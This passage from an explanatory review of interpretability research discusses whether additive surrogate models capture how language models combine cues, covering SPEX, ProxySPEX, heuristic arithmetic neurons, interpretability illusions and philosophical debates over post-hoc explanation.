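3. Dividing by four gives −1 for the constant, +1 for the units, +1 for the numerals and +1 for the interaction.

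The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 16 different draws of animals, and also with lists of 12 and 14 animals. This took about 344,000 queries per language model.

| Ten positions, average of 16 draws | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 87.3% of the variance | not given as a number |
| Main effects and pairs | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Larger groups | 3.2% | 4.8% |

These lists have a largely additive effect on both models. The main effects of ten cues would capture only about 1 per cent of the variance of a random function, so the formula's flexibility cannot explain this result. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 45 pairs together account for 9.5 per cent of the variance, and a typical pair's coefficient is about a sixth as large as a typical animal's. For the longer lists, the share of the variance also fell with every increase in group size. Main effects again had the largest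 share when ten sentences, each in two wordings, replaced the animals.

Even so, the interactions are large enough to matter for individual predictions. The additive model leaves 12.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, so its predictions are typically off by about 36 per cent of the standard deviation of the log-odds. Adding pairwise interactions to the model halves this error.

### Larger sets of options

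Boix-Adsera and Tessler also fitted additive surrogates in settings with too many combinations to query them all. They used 16 language models, three questions and four kinds of irrelevant text: lists of ten animals from a pool of 200, a 20-sentence story with ten paraphrases of each sentence, the same story with typing errors, and a block of technical metadata. For each model, question and kind of text, they fitted a surrogate to the log-odds on 12,000 random prompts.

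The median held-out R² was about 0.75, with values ranging from roughly 0.3 to 0.99 and 90% of them between 0.54 and 0.93. The fit was worse on average for typing errors and better for metadata.

These scores are better evidence about interactions than R² usually is. The surrogate has a separate weight for every option in every position, so it can capture any curved effect. The rest of the prompt never changes, so no uncoded cue can affect the output, and exact log-odds contain no sampling noise. Any variance the surrogate doesn't explain must therefore come from interactions or estimation error. For the stories and the metadata, which need fewer than 200 weights, estimation error should be no more than a few per cent of the unexplained variance. An R² of 0.75 there means that interactions account for almost a quarter of the total variance, and an R² of 0.3 would mean that they account for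 most of it.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe the effects as close to additive. That description is fair for the lists with two animals per position, but less so for the typical setting in this larger collection.

The additive fit was generally worse when animals could appear more than once in a list. A second mention of an animal may have a different effect from the first, which would be an interaction between positions. But the test does not establish this, because the researchers fitted the weights to random lists without repeats and then applied them to the lists with the highest and lowest predicted scores. Some of the larger errors could come from how unusual those lists are.

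### SPEX: finding a few interactions among many words

A passage of several hundred words has too many combinations of words to query them all, and even a list of all pairs becomes unwieldy. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions without listing every candidate. Like LIME, it explains a single input. The cues are the input's words or sentences, and each is either kept or masked (replaced by a placeholder). The output is the log-odds of a class or, for generated text, a measure of how probable the original answer remains after masking.

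SPEX assumes that only a small number of interactions have large coefficients. It then works as follows:

1. It sets up eight switches, each of which reverses the masking of a random half of the words. The switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, so there are 256 masked versions of the text. The language model processes all of them.
2. A transform like the one above turns the 256 outputs into 256 coefficients. Each is a sum of many coefficients of the full function, because different groups of words can respond to the switches in the same way. If few interactions are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient.
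3. To find out which words belong to it, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with a fixed set of words reversed. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of those words. After several repeats with different sets, the pattern of sign changes identifies the interaction.
4. SPEX does all this with three different random sets of switches. Two large coefficients that fall into the same sum in one set will probably be separate in another. Once SPEX knows one of them, it can subtract it and look for the next.

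A three-word text shows how the third step works. Each x is +1 if its word is kept and −1 if it is masked. Suppose we always keep or mask words 1 and 3 together. Then x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ are equal in every query, and the transform gives only the sum of their coefficients, say 3. Now we repeat the queries but reverse whether word 1 is masked. A result of −3 means the interaction is x₁x₂, and a result of 3 means it is x₂x₃. Any other result means that both have nonzero coefficients.

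Reversing one word at a time would need as many repeats as there are words. SPEX instead takes the sets of words from an error-correcting code, a technique that engineers use to recover messages from noisy transmissions. To identify up to t words among n, it then needs only about t × log₂ n repeats. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so the total is

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n

For 1,000 words, this is about 38,000 queries. A thousand words form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

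The researchers tested SPEX on film reviews with a small classifier, and on two sets of reading-comprehension questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured fidelity as R² on 10,000 new random maskings of each text. On long texts, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than additive methods.

The clearest example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the two words together. In an idealised version, the output is +2 if both words are kept or both are masked, and −2 if only one is kept. This output equals 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are +1 for a kept word and −1 for a masked one. A weighted sum fitted to all four cases would give both words a weight of zero.

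In another test, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards this wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. One example cannot confirm this explanation, but it would have been harder to spot from separate word scores.

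SPEX can fail when the assumption of few large interactions is wrong. If hundreds of small interactions share the variance, nearly every sum in the second step mixes several of them, and the sign changes no longer identify any one group.

### ProxySPEX: fewer queries

Querying a large model tens of thousands of times per text takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by also assuming that large interactions come with large effects of their parts. If three words interact strongly, for example, some of the pairs and single words among them should also have large coefficients.

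To test this, the researchers took the largest coefficients for a text, removed one word at a time from each group, and checked whether the smaller group was also among the largest. Suppose the largest coefficients are the constant, word 1, word 2 and the pair of words 1 and 3. The pair scores ½ because word 1 is on the list but word 3 is not. The others score 1, so the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4, or 87.5 per cent. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the average was always above 80 per cent. The models tested were a text classifier and an image-and-text model, which do not generate text, so it is less certain that chatbots behave the same way.

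The expansion itself also makes this result more likely. For the rule "all three words are present", it gives equal coefficients to each word, each pair and the group of three, so words that matter only in combination will pass the test.

ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Mask the text at random in α × n × log₂ n different ways, with α between 2 and 8, and query the language model each time.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs.
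3. Convert the trees into coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the experiments.
4. If it improves the predictions, estimate these coefficients again with a regression on the collected outputs.

The third step needs no further queries, because every tree has an exact expansion. Suppose a tree gives 4 if words 1 and 2 are both kept, and 0 otherwise. When word 1 is kept, the output is 4 or 0 depending on word 2, which is 2 + 2x₂. When word 1 is masked, the output is 0. The average of these two branches is 1 + x₂, and half their difference is also 1 + x₂. The tree is the average plus x₁ times half the difference:

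1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

For a text of 100 sentences, ProxySPEX uses about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, compared with about 25,000 for SPEX with its standard settings. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same fidelity. Computing time fell by less, about threefold for the film reviews and fivefold for the images, partly because fitting the trees takes time.

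Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was on average about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a lasso without interactions. The lasso is a more demanding baseline than Shapley values, which are not designed to predict outputs and can have a negative R² when used to do so. With more queries, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped, as we would expect if the lasso's remaining errors come from interactions and not from a shortage of data. SPEX often did no better than the lasso here, but in most cases it had far fewer queries than its standard settings require.

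ProxySPEX uses boosted trees, so it shares their weakness at finding interactions among features whose smaller groups have no effect. In a simulation with ten such interactions of five features each, boosted trees performed poorly. SPEX does not depend on smaller groups having large coefficients, so it is the better choice for rules that resemble exclusive-or, if the researcher can run the queries it needs.

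### Idioms and sentence structure

Another approach starts from pairs of words that ought to interact. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, give the final version of the study of BERT and GPT-2 discussed earlier. Their measure compares four outputs:

interaction = ‖all − without A − without B + without both‖ / ‖all‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, since the output covers many possible next words. If the output were a single number, equal to 10 for the full text, 7 without word A, 6 without word B and 5 without both, the interaction would be |10 − 7 − 6 + 5| / 10 = 0.2. A Shapley interaction averages this kind of difference over random choices of which other words are also missing.

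In the final version, words from the same fixed expression interact more than average pairs in both models and at all the distances tested. Interactions are stronger in expressions whose words change their meaning, like "close call", than in expressions whose words keep their meaning, like "near miss". The words in both kinds of expression often occur together, so frequent co-occurrence alone would not explain the difference.

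The results on grammar are much weaker. Singhvi and colleagues counted the grammatical links separating two words and compared pairs at the same distance in the text. In GPT-2, words separated by fewer links interacted slightly more, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.09. A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in ranks, so the paper's term "strong correlation" is too generous. In BERT, some correlations were positive and others negative. In the 2024 version of the paper, Singhvi and colleagues had reported the opposite, with interactions more strongly related to grammar in BERT than in GPT-2. The two versions cut the sentences to different lengths (50 tokens and then 20), which may have contributed to the change. Because the finding reversed between versions, it is weak evidence about how either model uses grammar.

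The researchers converted the models' outputs to probabilities before measuring, which could also inflate these interactions, because cues that are additive in log-odds can interact in probabilities. The contrast between idioms and other pairs may well hold on another scale, but the absolute size of the interactions would probably change.

### Why do the results differ?

Lists of animals and words in a review are very different inputs. An animal in a list before an unrelated question has no reason to change the meaning of the next animal. Each one moves the answer a little, and small effects tend to look additive even when the underlying rule is not. Suppose two cues enter a product:

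(1 + ax₁)(1 + ax₂) = 1 + ax₁ + ax₂ + a²x₁x₂

The interaction makes up 0.5 per cent of the variance if a is 0.1 and 11 per cent if a is 0.5, although the cues combine in the same way in both cases.

Words in a sentence depend on each other for their meaning, as "never" and "fails" do, so we should expect larger interactions between them. But SPEX and ProxySPEX measure these interactions on texts with about half the words missing. The split between main effects and interactions depends on the sample of inputs, and a language model may combine the remaining words differently when so much text is missing. The studies of lists and paraphrases avoid this problem because they use only complete prompts.

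In a task such as comparing lengths, the correct answer determines how the cues combine. The effects of numerals and units can add on a logarithmic scale, but the effects of the numerals and the question's choice of "larger" or "smaller" cannot, because swapping that word reverses the effect of the numerals. This is true even if the same model responds additively to a list of animals.

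## Does a surrogate that fits well show how the model decides?

Hoffman warned that different formulas can reproduce the same human judgements, and the same is true of language models' choices. One model might weigh all the cues while another ignores most of them, yet both could give the same answer to every question. A surrogate that predicts one model's choices would then predict the other's equally well, without showing how either decides.

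### Weighing the cues or stopping at the first difference

Suppose a model chooses between two drugs by comparing their efficacy first. If one is more effective, the model picks it and ignores everything else. If they are equally effective, it compares safety, and if they are equally safe too, it compares durability. Psychologists call this a lexicographic rule because a dictionary also orders words by the first letter that differs.

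Each difference can be coded as +1 if the first drug is better, −1 if the second is better and 0 if they are equal. A weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 then reproduces the model's choice in all 27 combinations. (If the drugs are equal on every cue, both the rule and the sum give a tie.) Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so the later cues can never outweigh a difference on an earlier one.

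| Efficacy | Safety | Durability | Weighted sum | Choice under the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +7 | First drug |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | First drug |
| 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Second drug |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | First drug |

The weak-inference objection to linear models of human judges was that a wrong model can correlate almost perfectly with their judgements, and here the wrong model predicts every choice.

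Comparing two numbers is another case where two different methods always give the same answer. To find the larger of 482 and 479, we can go digit by digit from the left and stop at the tens, where they first differ, or we can subtract one number from the other. Subtracting is a weighted sum of the digit differences, with weights of 100, 10 and 1.

Log-probability margins can distinguish the two processes. If a model adds up the cues and its margin equals the sum, the margin is 7 when the first drug is ahead on everything and 1 when it is ahead on efficacy but behind on the rest. If the model stops at efficacy, the margin is the same in both cases. Suppose the stopping model's margin is always +1 or −1 when the drugs differ. If all 27 combinations are equally common, the best linear surrogate for this margin has weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/9. Its R² is 7/9, or about 0.78, although it still predicts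 every choice correctly. For the model that adds, R² would be 1.

An R² below 1 does not prove that a model stops early, though. Another model could add up all the cues and answer with the same confidence whatever the size of the sum. Its margins on these 27 combinations would be identical to the stopping model's.

A researcher can test this more directly by changing a cue that the stopping rule would never reach. If the drugs differ in efficacy, reversing their order on durability leaves the stopping model's margin unchanged but shifts the adding model's margin by 2. Neither model's choice changes, so a researcher who recorded only choices couldn't use this test to tell the models apart.

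Sasaki and colleagues fitted their surrogates to margins, which carry more information than choices. However, they say that a model aggregates heuristics if a weighted combination of cues can predict its preference, and a stopping model could meet that definition.

The boundary figures reconstructed earlier are evidence against the two simplest stopping rules for quantities. A model that compared units first would clearly favour the larger unit whenever the units differ. A model that compared numerals first would favour the larger numeral equally strongly whether or not the units match. Qwen3-4B-Base seems to follow neither rule, since it clearly favours the larger numeral when the units match but only slightly when they differ.

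### Heuristic neurons in arithmetic

More direct evidence about the process comes from inside the model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for it in four language models that solved short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They describe the method and results mainly for Llama3-8B:

1. They ran the model on one problem and on a random second one, such as "21 + 17 =". Then they repeated the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads turned out to copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The feed-forward layers there, from about the middle of the network onwards, produce the answer.
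2. They did the same with single neurons in those layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.
3. They recorded how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and compared the result with a list of simple patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". A pattern that covered 1,000 problems, for example, matched a neuron if at least 600 of them were among the 1,000 that activated it most.

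For each operator, 91 per cent of the 3,200 selected neurons matched at least one pattern. The researchers compiled the list of patterns after looking at the neurons, which makes a high share less surprising. They acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns that people can recognise.

Switching neurons off provides stronger evidence. When the researchers disabled all neurons that matched one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. In a second test, they disabled neurons for each problem separately, choosing them from the patterns that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from patterns that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they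 examined. The patterns therefore predict which neurons matter for which problems.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined contribution towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The strength of the contributions seems to matter more than their number, as we would expect in a weighted sum.

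How far does this support the idea that a language model adds up cues? The output of a feed-forward layer is

output = Σₙ aₙvₙ

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is a fixed vector that the activation multiplies. This formula holds for every such layer by design, whatever the neurons respond to. The sum runs over neurons, and a single neuron can respond to several cues jointly. Take a neuron that is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180:

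| | Subtract 68 | Subtract 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Start from 226 | 158: active | 58: inactive |
| Start from 326 | 258: inactive | 158: active |

This is the exclusive-or pattern, which a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers cannot express. A linear surrogate would capture the neuron's effect if its features included the range of the result, but not if it treated the two numbers as separate cues.

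The study is good evidence that these models combine many rough patterns, but it does not show that their answers are additive in simple properties of the input. The results may not carry over to the comparison of quantities. Llama3-8B reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas the Qwen3 models in the quantity study read digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read digits separately might work differently.

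### Simplified models on new inputs

A surrogate that describes the real process should also work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this for a different kind of approximation. They simplified the internal workings of small language models and checked whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals.

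One model learned to continue strings of brackets in which every closing bracket must match the right opening one, as in "([]{})". The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To find the matching bracket, the model compared internal vectors for different positions in the string. When researchers reduced these vectors to their four most important dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right.

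Another simplification made the model attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on strings with deeper nesting. Relying on it would therefore lead someone to overestimate the original model, whereas the first simplification would lead them to underestimate it.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplified model keeps coarse features, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth is odd or even. These features are enough for strings like those in the training data, but the original model also uses finer features that matter on other strings.

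Models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not fall on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head lowered agreement on these predictions to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

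These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in large language models. But as in the earlier exclusive-or example, testing on held-out examples from the same source would not reveal the problem.

### A close copy can lose the network's advantage

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested linear surrogates against both real outcomes and the networks they copied. These were small regression networks, with one or two hidden layers, that predict a number from a table of data, and none was a language model. The paper defines a network's linearity score as the fidelity (R²) of its best linear surrogate.

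In a test with medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced the network's predictions closely. It was much worse at predicting the actual costs:

| Model | R² for actual costs |
|---|---|
| Linear regression fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over a linear regression comes from what the surrogate leaves out. For example, suppose a network predicts an outcome perfectly and 92 per cent of the outcome's variance is linear. A linear regression fitted to the outcome would have an R² of 0.92, and so would a surrogate fitted to the network's predictions. The network's whole advantage is the remaining 8 per cent, which both linear models miss.

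This does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the direct regression. If the network had learned the true average cost for every combination of inputs, its best linear surrogate would match the best linear regression on the costs. So the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 must come from errors in what the network learned, or from how the surrogate was fitted and tested. The paper does not separate these causes.

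Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of areas by income. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the richest tenth, although its fidelity to the network was about the same in both. Fidelity therefore does not show whether the surrogate or the network is more accurate.

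A similar check would be easy to run on language models. In the quantity study, for example, if the language model is right more often than the signs-only surrogate on close comparisons with different units, the surrogate is missing part of what the model can do.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a related argument about models of natural phenomena. A model can predict a phenomenon accurately without working the way the phenomenon works, and even a perfect explanation of that model would then describe only the model. Similarly, a surrogate can predict a language model's outputs without sharing that model's structure. For Oh and Jin, a faithful explanation must correctly report what the model relies on or computes, which is a stricter standard than a high R².

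### Is a surrogate that is sometimes wrong an explanation?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a good fit does not show how the model decides. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, we could use it instead of the original. A surrogate used to explain the original must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and we may not know which ones.

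Rudin's more important objection is that even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly with the original model may use different features from it. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

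A linear model can give weight to a cue that doesn't affect the score. Suppose the score falls steeply between the ages of 20 and 30 and then levels off. A straight line through the scores will be too high at 30 and too low at 20 and 40. If one group has unusually few 30-year-olds, the regression can then give membership of that group a positive weight.

Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. For important decisions, she would replace the original model with one that people can understand directly. She argues that the replacement is often nearly as accurate when the data are structured and have meaningful features. That advice is harder to apply to language models, which work with free text.

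Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates. He breaks the objection down into three premises:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
2. It does not reproduce the original's outputs perfectly.
3. A surrogate with both of these properties probably does not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third, because scientists learn from models that are false in the same ways. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as non-interacting. Real molecules do interact, and the law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, but it still helps us understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

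The comparison is only partly persuasive, because physicists know when the gas law fails, but researchers often do not know when a surrogate does. Fleisher also says that idealisations can identify factors that make no difference, but a linear surrogate does not do this reliably when cues interact. In the earlier example with equal numbers of questions about the larger and the smaller length, the numeral cue had a weight of zero even though reversing it changed every answer.

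Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, and asks whether a particular distortion suits a stated purpose. One possible test she describes is whether the surrogate gives the same output as the original for every input. Another is whether the original's decision stays the same when the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant are removed. She finds that LIME and SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values, risk failing such tests. In one comparison she cites, even the best method agreed with the original only about 85 per cent of the time.

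The weighted sum in the drug example would pass both of Sullivan's tests for choices. It matches the stopping model in all 27 combinations, and setting a difference to zero produces another of those 27. The tests would show how the choice depends on the cues, but not whether the model adds them up.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that approximate explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them empirically. Oh deliberately excludes generative models, so applying the argument to language models extends it beyond its original scope. In the later paper, Oh and Jin are more cautious and say that such explanations can suggest hypotheses only with support from other evidence.

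Rudin's objection seems right when someone uses a surrogate to explain an individual decision, but the reply seems to hold for more limited questions. For example, the surrogate for GPT-4's medical estimates can show whether diabetes or smoking raises those estimates more on average, even though it predicts a negative risk for some healthy patients.

### Tests that can tell processes apart

**Changing one cue at a time.** A researcher can change one cue, keep the others fixed and compare the change in the margin with the surrogate's prediction. It is important to repeat this from different starting points. Take the two models that choose between drugs, and move durability from −1 to +1:

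| Starting point | Change in the adding model's margin | Change in the stopping model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy and safety equal | +2 | +2 |
| First drug more effective | +2 | 0 |

The first starting point alone would not reveal any difference between the models.

In a real prompt, changing one cue can easily change another. Replacing 110 cm with 90 cm lowers the value and also reduces the number of digits, while replacing it with 190 cm changes only the value.

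This method can also compare a model's stated reasons with those recovered by a surrogate, as the earlier occlusion test did. That test recorded only whether the choice changed, and measuring margins could have revealed smaller effects.

Another option is to look for new kinds of input on which the possible processes lead to different choices. Suppose the drugs can now differ by up to two levels, and the first is one level ahead on efficacy, two behind on safety and one behind on durability. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the sum is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, so the adding model picks the second drug, while the stopping model still picks the first.

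If the language model picks the first drug, a researcher could still fit a weighted sum to that choice by changing the weights to 9, 3 and 1. If the drugs can differ by up to four levels, the sum needs weights such as 25, 5 and 1. Having to change the weights each time the range grows would be evidence against a fixed weighted sum. But weights of 100, 10 and 1 would match the stopping rule for differences of up to nine levels, so choices alone may still not show whether the model uses a weighted sum or the stopping rule.

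**Intervening on activations.** A language model that answers immediately runs through the same layers for every prompt, so it cannot stop early. It may compute the difference in durability even when efficacy decides the choice. A probe might find that difference in the model's activations, but this would not show whether the difference affects the answer, which is what matters here.

To test this, a researcher could replace the activations that represent durability with those from a prompt that reverses the durability difference. This should always shift the margin in an adding model, but in a stopping model it should do so only when the drugs are equal on efficacy and safety. Distributed Alignment Search could help locate the relevant activations.

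Researchers disagree about how much such interventions prove. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods like Distributed Alignment Search can produce "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention changes the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of the method, respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the interventions.

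An intervention is stronger evidence for a proposed process if the process also predicts when the intervention should have no effect. If the stopping model is right, swapping the durability difference should change the answer when the drugs are otherwise equal, but should change neither the answer nor the margin when one drug is more effective.
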